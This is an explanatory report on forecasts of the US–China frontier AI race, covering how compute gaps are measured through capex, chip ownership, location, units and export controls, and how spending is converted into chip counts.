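# US and Chinese compute spending in forecasts of who leads frontier AI

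## What these forecasts predict and what goes into them

Forecasts of the AI competition between the United States and China predict which country will have the most capable AI models in a given year, and by how wide a margin. Most start from compute, the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models. Compute is easier to count than talent or good ideas because companies report what they spend on data centres, chipmakers publish how fast their chips are, and customs offices record shipments. Forecasters use these records to calculate the compute gap, which is US compute divided by Chinese compute at a stated date, using a stated counting method.

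These forecasts usually predict a capability lag, the number of months by which one country's best models trail the other's. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, predicts that China will be three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, describes an American lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens its limits on China's access to chips and models, and a near tie if it does not. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay, Dan Wang put the current lag at six to nine months and the compute gap at roughly seven.

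These forecasts concern the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and a country can trail there and still benefit greatly from AI. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all mental work). Chan described an effort that runs from chips to applications. Anthropic also treats domestic adoption and sales abroad as separate areas of competition, where China could gain ground with slightly weaker models.

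### Why forecasters count compute

Compute limits what a developer can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many users it can serve.

Training is the computation that produces a model. Chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The size of one such computation, called a training run, is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that pace, a developer that has just enough compute for a frontier run today and adds none will have about one-eighteenth of what it needs two years later (4.2 × 4.2 ≈ 17.6). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for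 Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the growth in chips, from about 25,000 to train GPT-4 to possibly millions for a single frontier model by 2030.

Researchers also need chips to test ideas before a big training run. The most common objection to counting compute is that clever people can make up for missing hardware by finding more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding those methods also takes compute, because more compute allows more experiments. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best human AI researchers, sped up progress by a factor of only 25 when compute stayed the same. If that is roughly right, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference. The factor of 25 comes from the group's own model and has not been observed, but company budgets support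 the same conclusion. By the group's figures, OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

Running a finished model, called inference, takes chips, so a company's compute limits how many people it can serve and how much each can ask for. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, applies this to AI systems that do whole jobs. Parrack estimates that with nine times China's compute, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

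Forecasts also consider inputs other than compute. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves chips as the only American advantage. The AI Futures Project suspects that the United States is ahead on algorithms too. China lags by well under a year despite a sevenfold gap in compute, so it is risky to infer the size of one gap directly from the other. Anthropic attributes the small lag to Chinese talent, to American chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or use abroad, and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. The AI Futures Project puts more weight on how American companies divide the country's compute among themselves.

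### Capex, chips, stocks and flows

Capex, short for capital expenditure, is what a company spends on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The biggest spenders are hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon in the United States and Alibaba in China, which run very large cloud data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) put the year's spending on compute clusters by America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP. Capex also covers land, buildings and power equipment, and a cloud company's total includes ordinary computing as well as AI, so it does not show how many AI chips the company bought.

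An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Training and inference consist mostly of such calculations. AI chips vary widely in speed, so forecasters convert them into a common unit, often the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A million chips with half the H100's performance count as 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Then there is the difference between a stock and a flow. The installed base is all the AI compute in place at a given date. Yearly additions are what a country adds to it in twelve months. Suppose two countries, with invented numbers in H100-equivalents, and suppose that nobody retires any chips:

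| | Country A | Country B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base, start of year | 10 million | 2 million | 5 |
| Added during the year | 5 million | 0.5 million | 10 |
| Installed base, end of year | 15 million | 2.5 million | 6 |

Country A adds ten times as much compute as country B in a year, but its lead in installed compute rises only from 5 times to 6 times. After a second identical year, the lead is 6.7 times. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the facts and still quote different numbers, one giving 10 and the other 6. This explains some of the spread in published figures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, projected a gap of 21 to 49 times for compute produced in 2026 if China got no American chips, while Wang's figure of seven is for capacity already in place.

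### From spending to a lead

A forecast that runs the whole way from budgets to geopolitics goes through seven steps.

1. Project what companies and governments in each country will spend.
2. Convert the money into chips, allowing for the higher price that Chinese buyers pay for the same performance.
3. Estimate how many AI chips Chinese factories can finish, since money cannot buy chips that nobody makes.
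4. Add the foreign chips that China imports or smuggles in, and those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.
5. Work out how much of the national total one developer could use.
6. Turn the difference in compute into months of capability lag.
7. Ask whether governments and companies that expect such a lag will hurry or slow down.

The AI Futures Project drew on reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimated that export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for them. Together, these figures imply that American companies were buying about 6.4 times as much new compute (4 × 1.6), assuming they pay what Chinese companies would have paid without the controls. The group also estimated that 75 percent of the world's AI chips in place in 2024 were in the United States and 15 percent were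 in China, a ratio of 5 to 1, and expected those shares to hold through 2027.

The group next considered how much compute a single developer would have. In its scenario, China pools two-thirds of its compute, or 10 percent of the world's, in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which is why the group expects a lag of months, not years. The assumption about pooling therefore affects the result more than any plausible error in the spending figures. CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China only needs to gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up.

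The early steps also depend on one another. McGuire argues that Chinese hyperscalers have low capex because they cannot get the chips to fill advanced data centres. The head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek has said much the same, in a remark quoted by the Institute for Progress: "Money has never been the problem for us". If they are right, low Chinese spending is partly a result of the export controls, and a forecaster who starts from that spending and then subtracts more for the controls may be counting the same obstacle twice. Anthropic partly disagrees, arguing that Chinese developers are short of revenue and capital as well as chips. The research group Epoch AI gives this some support in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of its estimates, which says that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the controls loosen,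 Chinese capex should jump as soon as chips are on sale if chips are the constraint, but it would rise much less if money is.

Anthropic wants the United States to widen its lead over China, partly because it fears that a close race would push companies to release models with less safety testing. Parrack thinks the lead is already large enough for the United States to deliberately slow its own research.

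### US export controls since 2022

Export controls are US and allied rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips, memory and chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules. Before 2022, BIS mostly restricted sales to named Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

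- October 2022: BIS banned exports to China of AI chips equal to or better than Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, and restricted chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the limits, BIS brought in limits on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's calculating speed, and on performance density.
- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that every leading AI chip needs.
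- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration dropped in May.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that the far stronger H200 could go to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra records, and in January BIS began to review such sales case by case.
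- November 2026: BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The date of a forecast therefore matters a good deal. Before December 2025, a forecaster could reasonably leave H200s out of China's total, and until November 2026, renting American chips abroad was legal and barely restricted.

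### Who makes the forecasts

Several of the most detailed forecasts come from people who want export controls kept or tightened. McGuire's analysis for CFR argues against selling H200s to China. IFP has opposed sales of the H20, the H200 and the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for the Chinese market. Anthropic calls for tighter rules on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. It gives safety and political reasons, and it also competes with the Chinese developers whose compute those rules would cut. The AI Futures Project wants strict enforcement if the two countries race, but says it would prefer that they stop racing and agree on an international framework.

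Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it drew 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from China before the controls, according to McGuire. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) calls the Chinese market "massively lucrative" for the company. According to the Congressional Research Service, the general argument for selling is that it keeps American firms competitive, keeps Chinese customers dependent on them, and gives China less reason to build its own chip industry. The usual reply is that Beijing set out to build one in 2014, years before the controls began.

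Epoch AI does mostly measurement, tracking chip imports, data centres, smuggling and chip production. Other forecasters use work of this kind, whatever policy they favour. Banks, rating agencies and Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, write largely for clients and investors. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) is one example. McGuire uses Goldman Sachs's projections of Chinese and American capex.

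A forecaster's preference for export controls does not by itself make the forecast unreliable. McGuire's high case for Huawei doubles the central estimate of its chip output, which weakens the argument for keeping the controls, and Huawei still reaches only 4 percent of Nvidia's compute production in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The bigger problem is that people cite forecasts without their assumptions. Anthropic cites the same 4 and 2 percent, from an analysis of the two companies' product plans, as what Huawei "will produce", without mentioning a high case. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is below 4 percent.

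## Choosing what to count: location, ownership, use and units

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a December report for the Institute for Progress, projects the compute gap at the end of 2026 in several ways. The United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if chips are counted by location, and 8.1 times as much if they are counted by the home country of their users. The top five US developers would have, on average, 10 times as much as the top five Chinese developers, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18. For the same developers, the US advantage would be only 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory.

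All four figures can be right at once. Using the same report and the same date, a writer could quote 11 to stress the American lead or 6.2 to play it down. The interval around the developers' figure is wider than the spread among all four, so the choice of count is not the biggest source of uncertainty.

These figures also all measure stocks, meaning the total compute held at a given time. An earlier projection from the Institute for Progress instead covered the compute each country would obtain during 2026. The Institute projected that the United States would obtain 31 times as much as China, given a complete ban on exports and no smuggling.

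The drop from 11 to 8.1 shows roughly how much difference rented chips make. Suppose there is 1 unit of compute inside China and 11 inside the United States. If Chinese companies also rent r units in third countries, and nothing else changes, the US-to-China ratio by user is 11 ÷ (1 + r). That equals 8.1 when r is about 0.36, so Chinese companies would be renting a little over a third as much compute abroad as China has at home. If they rent inside the United States instead, the rented chips are also subtracted from the American total, and r is about 0.32. The real adjustment is more complicated, because American companies also use chips abroad and other foreign companies rent chips in America.

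### Assigning a chip to a country

Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, among the customers that rent AI compute from the American company Oracle. Suppose some of the chips ByteDance rents are in Malaysia. They would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. The Chinese government could not commandeer them, and the US government could order Oracle to cut ByteDance off, but ByteDance can train models on them until that happens.

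To measure location, Epoch AI combines customs records from around the world with data on Chinese production. Customs records are useful here because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, so most of them cross a border before use. By this count, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1, which is close to the "roughly seven times" in Freedom Frequency. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

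Estimates based on customs records depend partly on which country's records one uses. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Another method is to count known machines individually. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and found 75 percent of the total performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 percent in China. The AI Futures Project used the same 5-to-1 ratio for 2024, but the dataset covers only the supercomputers that researchers could find.

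Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by first estimating how many Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, mostly from company revenue and average prices, and then dividing them among buyers. For American hyperscalers, it uses Nvidia's remarks about its biggest customers, analysts' estimates and capital spending. For China, it uses Nvidia's revenue from the chips designed for that market (the A800, H800 and H20), adds earlier Chinese purchases of the A100, and assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median.

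Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 percent, about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies together. That is roughly double the gap between the two countries when compute is counted by location.

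Much of that difference probably comes from what the Chinese figure leaves out:

- Smuggled chips. Epoch AI now shows these as a separate category, so anyone who quotes the line for Chinese customers alone still misses them.
- Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which count as the cloud company's.
- Chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei, such as Cambricon.

The smuggled chips matter most for a count of what is inside China. Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts that total at about 20 million and Chinese companies' official holdings at a little over 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000. Adding it brings China to about 1.7 million, or 8 percent of the world total, close to the 10 percent in the customs data. The five companies' lead then falls from 14:1 to between 8:1 and 9:1. It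 would be about 11:1 with the low smuggling estimate (290,000) and 5.5:1 with the high one (1.6 million). The American side of the ratio barely changes, because most smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, and Epoch AI assumes that none came from the hyperscalers' share.

The ownership data also slightly overstate how many chips are in use in both countries. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later.

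Use is the hardest of these to measure because cloud companies rarely publish who rents what. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips in China and those that Chinese companies can reach elsewhere, including smuggled chips and Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague at ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is more convincing because they did not share their numbers until both had finished. However, the colleague acknowledged a good deal of guessing and thought that both estimates might be wrong in ways that cancel out. Both numbers are more than twice what Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

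Ownership is a misleading measure for American developers too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so ranking developers by the compute they own would put two of the leading ones near the bottom.

### Converting between units

Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the maximum number of 8-bit calculations the chip can do per second by the same figure for the H100. The number of bits is the precision, or how much detail the chip keeps about each number. If a chip cannot work in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. The US export rules instead account for precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits to get its total processing performance, so a chip that does half as many calculations per second at twice the precision gets the same score.

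Counting chips without converting them to compute makes China look much closer to the US. According to 何's account of the customs data, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but 10 percent of the compute. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere (10 ÷ 18 compared with 90 ÷ 82).

Some forecasters use the newer B300 as their unit. Epoch AI equates 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, with about 250,000 H100s, so one B300 equals roughly 2.5 H100s in computing power. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. That is roughly 17 million H100-equivalents against 155,000 to 400,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. This gap is far bigger than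 any of the others because it compares production and leaves out every Nvidia chip that China buys, smuggles or rents.

An H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak calculating speed. ChinaTalk points out that memory and software also determine how useful a chip is, and Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their performance in practice. Memory bandwidth is especially important when a model answers users. The model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each piece the chips have to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. In training, chips process large batches of text together, so they do far more calculation for each read.

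This helps explain why the gap for the top five developers is 10 to 1 in calculating speed but 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth. Relative to their speed, the Chinese developers' chips have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth as those of the American developers. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the US limits on calculating speed, has about 15 percent of the H100's speed but roughly 20 percent more bandwidth. A million H20s would add only 150,000 H100-equivalents to China's total, but for some inference work they could do as much as a million H100s.

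Electric power is the other common unit. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies have about 5 percent of the world's compute in H100-equivalents but about 11.5 percent in gigawatts, because their chips need more electricity for the same amount of calculation. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, is rated at 1,200 watts but can do as much calculation as about 2.5 H100s, which comes to 480 watts per H100-equivalent. An H20 is rated at 400 watts, which comes to about 2,700 watts per H100-equivalent.

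Whole data centres show the same pattern. The figures below come from Epoch AI, including its *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. CoreWeave is an American cloud company, and Abilene is a site in Texas that Oracle runs for OpenAI.

| | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, end of 2025 | 781,000 | 850 MW | 919 |
| Abilene, March 2026 | 510,000 | 590 MW | 864 |
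| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW | 402 |

A megawatt at Abilene supports about 1.8 times as much compute as a megawatt at Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger's compute per megawatt to fall as the site grows, so by 2028 a comparison in megawatts could understate the gap in compute even more.

Gigawatt figures can also mislead because people measure power at different points. The ownership data count only the chips' rated power. The table uses IT power, which also includes the rest of the servers and the networking. A whole site, with its cooling, draws roughly twice as much as its chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) state in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those were all H100s and the figure is IT power,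 which Epoch AI puts at 1,472 watts per H100, they amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents. If they were all B200s and the figure is the chips' rated power, they amount to about 3.1 million. The first number is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025, and the second is nearly twice the top of that range.

### Data-centre totals and official targets

The smallest published estimate of the US-China gap comes from counting data centres. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, also for SemiAnalysis, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) examined more than 1,000 Chinese facilities individually and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity. They put the United States at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1.

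The 24-gigawatt total covers all data centres, including those that run websites, phone networks and company records. SemiAnalysis plans to separate out AI capacity in a later version. Everlyn and colleagues also describe an industry that built many data centres for small customers before the AI boom and now has high vacancy but a shortage of AI capacity. A rough calculation suggests that AI chips need only about a sixth of the total. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would take up 4.2 gigawatts at Horinger's ratio.

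The count is still useful because it shows that China has, or can quickly build, somewhere to put more chips if it gets them. It also improves on other published estimates of Chinese capacity, which differ by a factor of 15. But it is easy to misuse. The 24 gigawatts exclude about 20 more with scheduled dates and another 30 that companies have only announced. Someone who added all three would get 74 gigawatts and could wrongly report that China had overtaken the United States.

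Official Chinese totals use exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations per second. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry is targeting 9,800 exaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity by 2030. Converting that into H100-equivalents requires knowing the precision of the calculations. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations per second and half as many in 16 bits, so the target could mean 5 million H100-equivalents or 10 million. Chipmakers also advertise speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, and if the total uses those speeds, the 8-bit figure falls to 2.5 million. A comparison would also depend on which chips count as intelligent computing and whether idle chips are included. For scale, Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

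### Matching the measure to the question

A single large training run depends on how many fast chips one developer can use together, whoever owns them. National totals can be a poor guide to this. Parrack puts the national gap at nine to one but thinks a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Serving users depends on all the chips a country's companies can access, and memory bandwidth deserves more weight than in training. For national capacity, the choice between counting chips by location and by use depends on whether the forecast assumes normal trade or a crisis in which governments cut off foreign customers.

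| Question | What to count | Unit | Gap at the end of 2026 (Pilz and Khan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the bigger training run? | Chips that one developer can use together, owned or rented | Calculating speed, in H100- or B300-equivalents | 10 to 1, average of the top five developers |
| Who can serve more users? | Chips that a country's companies can use for inference, wherever they are | Memory bandwidth, alongside calculating speed | 6.2 to 1 in bandwidth, top five developers |
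| What can a country's companies draw on in normal trade? | Chips by the user's home country | Calculating speed | 8.1 to 1 |
| What would a country still have if others cut it off? | Chips by location, smuggled ones included | Calculating speed | About 11 to 1 |

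## Projecting each country's spending and converting it into chips

The two most detailed projections of Chinese AI spending, both from September 2026, differ by only a billion dollars for 2026. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion on capex in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright forecast 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and over 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion) in 2027.

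Moody's expected the six largest US hyperscalers to spend more than $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. By 1 December, it had raised its 2027 forecast slightly, to more than $1 trillion, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Country and forecaster | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Moody's (September) | Six hyperscalers | over $785bn | nearly $1tn |
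| US, Moody's (December) | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave | $800bn | over $1tn |
| US, Rhodium (September) | US data-centre investment | about $800bn | – |
| China, Moody's (September) | Leading technology companies | $140bn | $165bn |
| China, Rhodium (September) | 13 companies, plus ByteDance | $139bn | $193bn |

Projected US spending of $785 billion in 2026 is 5.6 times China's $139 billion, and Moody's figure for China gives the same ratio. The two forecasts for China differ in 2027. If American companies spend $1 trillion that year, the ratio rises to 6.1 using Moody's figure for China and falls to 5.2 using Rhodium's.

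Rounding can hide that difference. Rhodium's growth rate of 39 percent raises 932 billion yuan to about 1.3 trillion, or $193 billion. Converting "1.2 trillion" at the same exchange rate gives only $179 billion and leaves the gap at 5.6. Caixin Global combines Moody's two Chinese figures into a range of $140–165 billion a year, and using the top of that range for 2026 gives a gap of 4.8.

### Which companies and funds the totals include

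The American figures cover everything the six companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, while Rhodium's Chinese figure is for AI infrastructure. S&P, another rating agency, includes SpaceX instead of CoreWeave in its six and expects the group to spend more than $7 trillion on AI and data centres between 2025 and 2030, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026).

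ByteDance is the biggest uncertainty on the Chinese side because it is private and does not report its capex as listed companies do. Rhodium's survey of 13 companies covers Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, three telecoms operators, two AI developers and four data-centre companies. ByteDance is not one of them, but Tian and Wright name its enlarged plan as the largest contributor to growth in 2026, so their total must include it.

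Moody's total also seems to include ByteDance. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together reported about 132 billion yuan ($20 billion) of capex for the quarter to June. Four quarters at that pace come to $79 billion, which is about $60 billion less than Moody's total, and ByteDance is the obvious candidate for most of the difference.

ByteDance's actual spending is uncertain. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported on 9 May that the company had raised its planned spending for the year from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion, according to AESOP Academy (2026). If Rhodium's total includes the full $70 billion, ByteDance accounts for half of it, and using $30 billion instead would lower China's total to $99 billion and widen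 the gap between US and Chinese spending to a factor of 7.9.

Some older comparisons leave out ByteDance. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* relays a Chinese blogger's count of capex over five years, which gives 5.36 trillion yuan for four American companies and 630 billion for seven Chinese ones, excluding ByteDance. The American total is about 8.5 times the Chinese total.

Rhodium counts the state-owned telecoms operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Moody's describes its group as technology companies, so it probably leaves the operators out. If so, the two totals for 2026 match partly by coincidence, and the forecasters must disagree about some individual companies.

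State funds are easy to count twice, because the money companies get from them and spend on servers already appears in the companies' capex. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), citing the Rhodium study, reports that state-owned funds and institutions supply about 25 percent of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. In chips and servers, they supply 47 percent, and banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14 percent.

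In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) state plan for a national network of data centres, or about $59 billion a year. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025 for the total investment they expected the network to attract. If all the plan's money were new, China's 2026 total would rise to $198 billion and the gap would fall to a factor of 4.0. Some of the money will presumably come from telecoms operators and cloud companies whose spending Rhodium has already counted, so the effect should be smaller.

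### How earlier forecasts fared

In December 2025, McGuire cited a Goldman Sachs projection that American cloud companies would go from spending seven times as much as their Chinese competitors to nine times as much by 2027, because Chinese capex would stay roughly flat. Chinese capex is instead on course to more than double in 2026, from $65 billion to $140 billion, according to Moody's. If American companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, Chinese companies would have to cut their spending to $111 billion, a fifth less than in 2026, for the ratio to reach nine.

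Another Goldman forecast did better, but only on the ratio of American to Chinese spending. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (November 2025) projected that China's top internet companies would spend more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15 to 20 percent of what American hyperscalers would spend. That implied American spending of $350–470 billion, or 5 to 6.7 times the Chinese total. Spending in both countries now looks likely to be about twice what Goldman expected, but the ratio is still within that range, at 5.6.

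At least one forecast of Chinese spending for 2025 was too high. Rhodium's 103 percent growth rate for 2026 implies that Chinese companies spent about 459 billion yuan in 2025.

- Bank of America had estimated in August 2025 that the year's total might reach 700 billion yuan, according to The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*.
- A team led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected 490 billion, with ByteDance and the telecoms operators included, as China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports.
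- UBS Securities estimated about 400 billion in December for the leading internet companies, according to Liu (2025), in *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*.

Bank of America may have counted more kinds of spending than Rhodium did, so its miss may be smaller than it looks.

It is also unclear whether the spending gap grew or shrank between 2025 and 2026, because estimates of American spending in 2025 range from 4 to 10 times Chinese spending. The AI Futures Project put the ratio at 4 for AI chips alone, Goldman put it at 7, and UBS at 10. Bank of America's estimate of Chinese spending was a fifth of expected American spending. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, reports that Rhodium had also put the 2025 ratio for data-centre investment at about 10. That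 is hard to reconcile with Rhodium's later figure of 459 billion yuan for China. Ten times that amount is about $650 billion, but Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a total of only $320 billion in 2025. The tenfold estimate probably used a narrower definition of Chinese spending.

### From dollars to chips

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement on compute to the AI 2027 scenario, converts a company's spending into chips with a short formula:

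H100-equivalents added = capex × share spent on AI servers ÷ cost per H100-equivalent

Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70 percent of it, or $56 billion, would go to AI servers. At about $23,000 per H100-equivalent, that buys 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Dean used the same method for the other companies, but skipped the 70 percent step for xAI, which had announced its server spending directly.

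| Company | Announced for 2025 | Share on AI servers | AI server spending | Cost per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80bn | 70% | $56bn | $23,000 | 2.4 million |
| Amazon | $100bn | 48% | $48bn | $22,000 | 2.2 million |
| Google | $75bn | 58% | $44bn | $20,000 | 2.2 million |
| Meta | $65bn | 54% | $35bn | $22,000 | 1.6 million |
| xAI | – | – | $30bn | $23,000 | 1.3 million |

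The weakest part of the projection is the share of each company's spending that goes to servers. Dean started from 2024 estimates by Omdia, a market-research firm, which gave shares of 55 percent for Microsoft, 50 for Meta, 42 for Google and 33 for Amazon, and raised all four. The cost per H100-equivalent had been falling quickly, and it differed between companies. In 2024 Microsoft paid about $39,000, while Google, which designs its own chips, paid $22,000.

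A calculation for 2026 needs an updated server price. Dean expected the total cost of ownership of an H100-equivalent to fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. These figures don't belong in the formula above, because total cost of ownership normally includes building and running costs as well as the server. The server share already removes the buildings, so dividing by total cost of ownership would subtract them twice. But if server prices also fell by a fifth between 2025 and 2026, the table's average of $22,000 would drop to about $18,000.

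A current price fits that. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, have been asking nearly $3 million for Nvidia's DGX B300 server, about eight times the US price. That implies a US price of about $370,000. The server holds eight B300s, or roughly 20 H100-equivalents, so American buyers pay about $18,500 per H100-equivalent.

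Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta together spend 57 percent of their capex on AI servers in Dean's table. Applying that share to the six American companies' $785 billion in capex gives $447 billion for AI servers, which would buy about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 at $18,000 each.

They almost certainly will not. The Institute for Progress, quoted by the Hudson Institute, estimates all US production in 2026 at about 17 million H100-equivalents, and other customers will buy some of those. If the six companies get three-quarters, they add 13 million and are in effect paying about $35,000 for each one. Perhaps power and construction now take a bigger share of their budgets, or they are paying in 2026 for chips that arrive in 2027. The production estimate could also be too low. Whatever the explanation, a forecast of the number of chips can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A comparison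 between the countries is safer, because an error in the price or the server share cancels out if it is the same for both.

### The price Chinese buyers pay

With the AI Futures Project's 60 percent premium for Chinese buyers, the worked example for 2026 is:

1. Spending gap: $785 billion ÷ $139 billion = 5.6.
2. Gap in yearly additions of compute: 5.6 × 1.6 = 9.0.

If the same 57 percent of spending goes to servers, Chinese companies would add 1.4 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents and American companies would add 13 to 25 million. The Chinese range is several times what the Institute for Progress estimates Huawei can make, so most of those chips would have to come from elsewhere.

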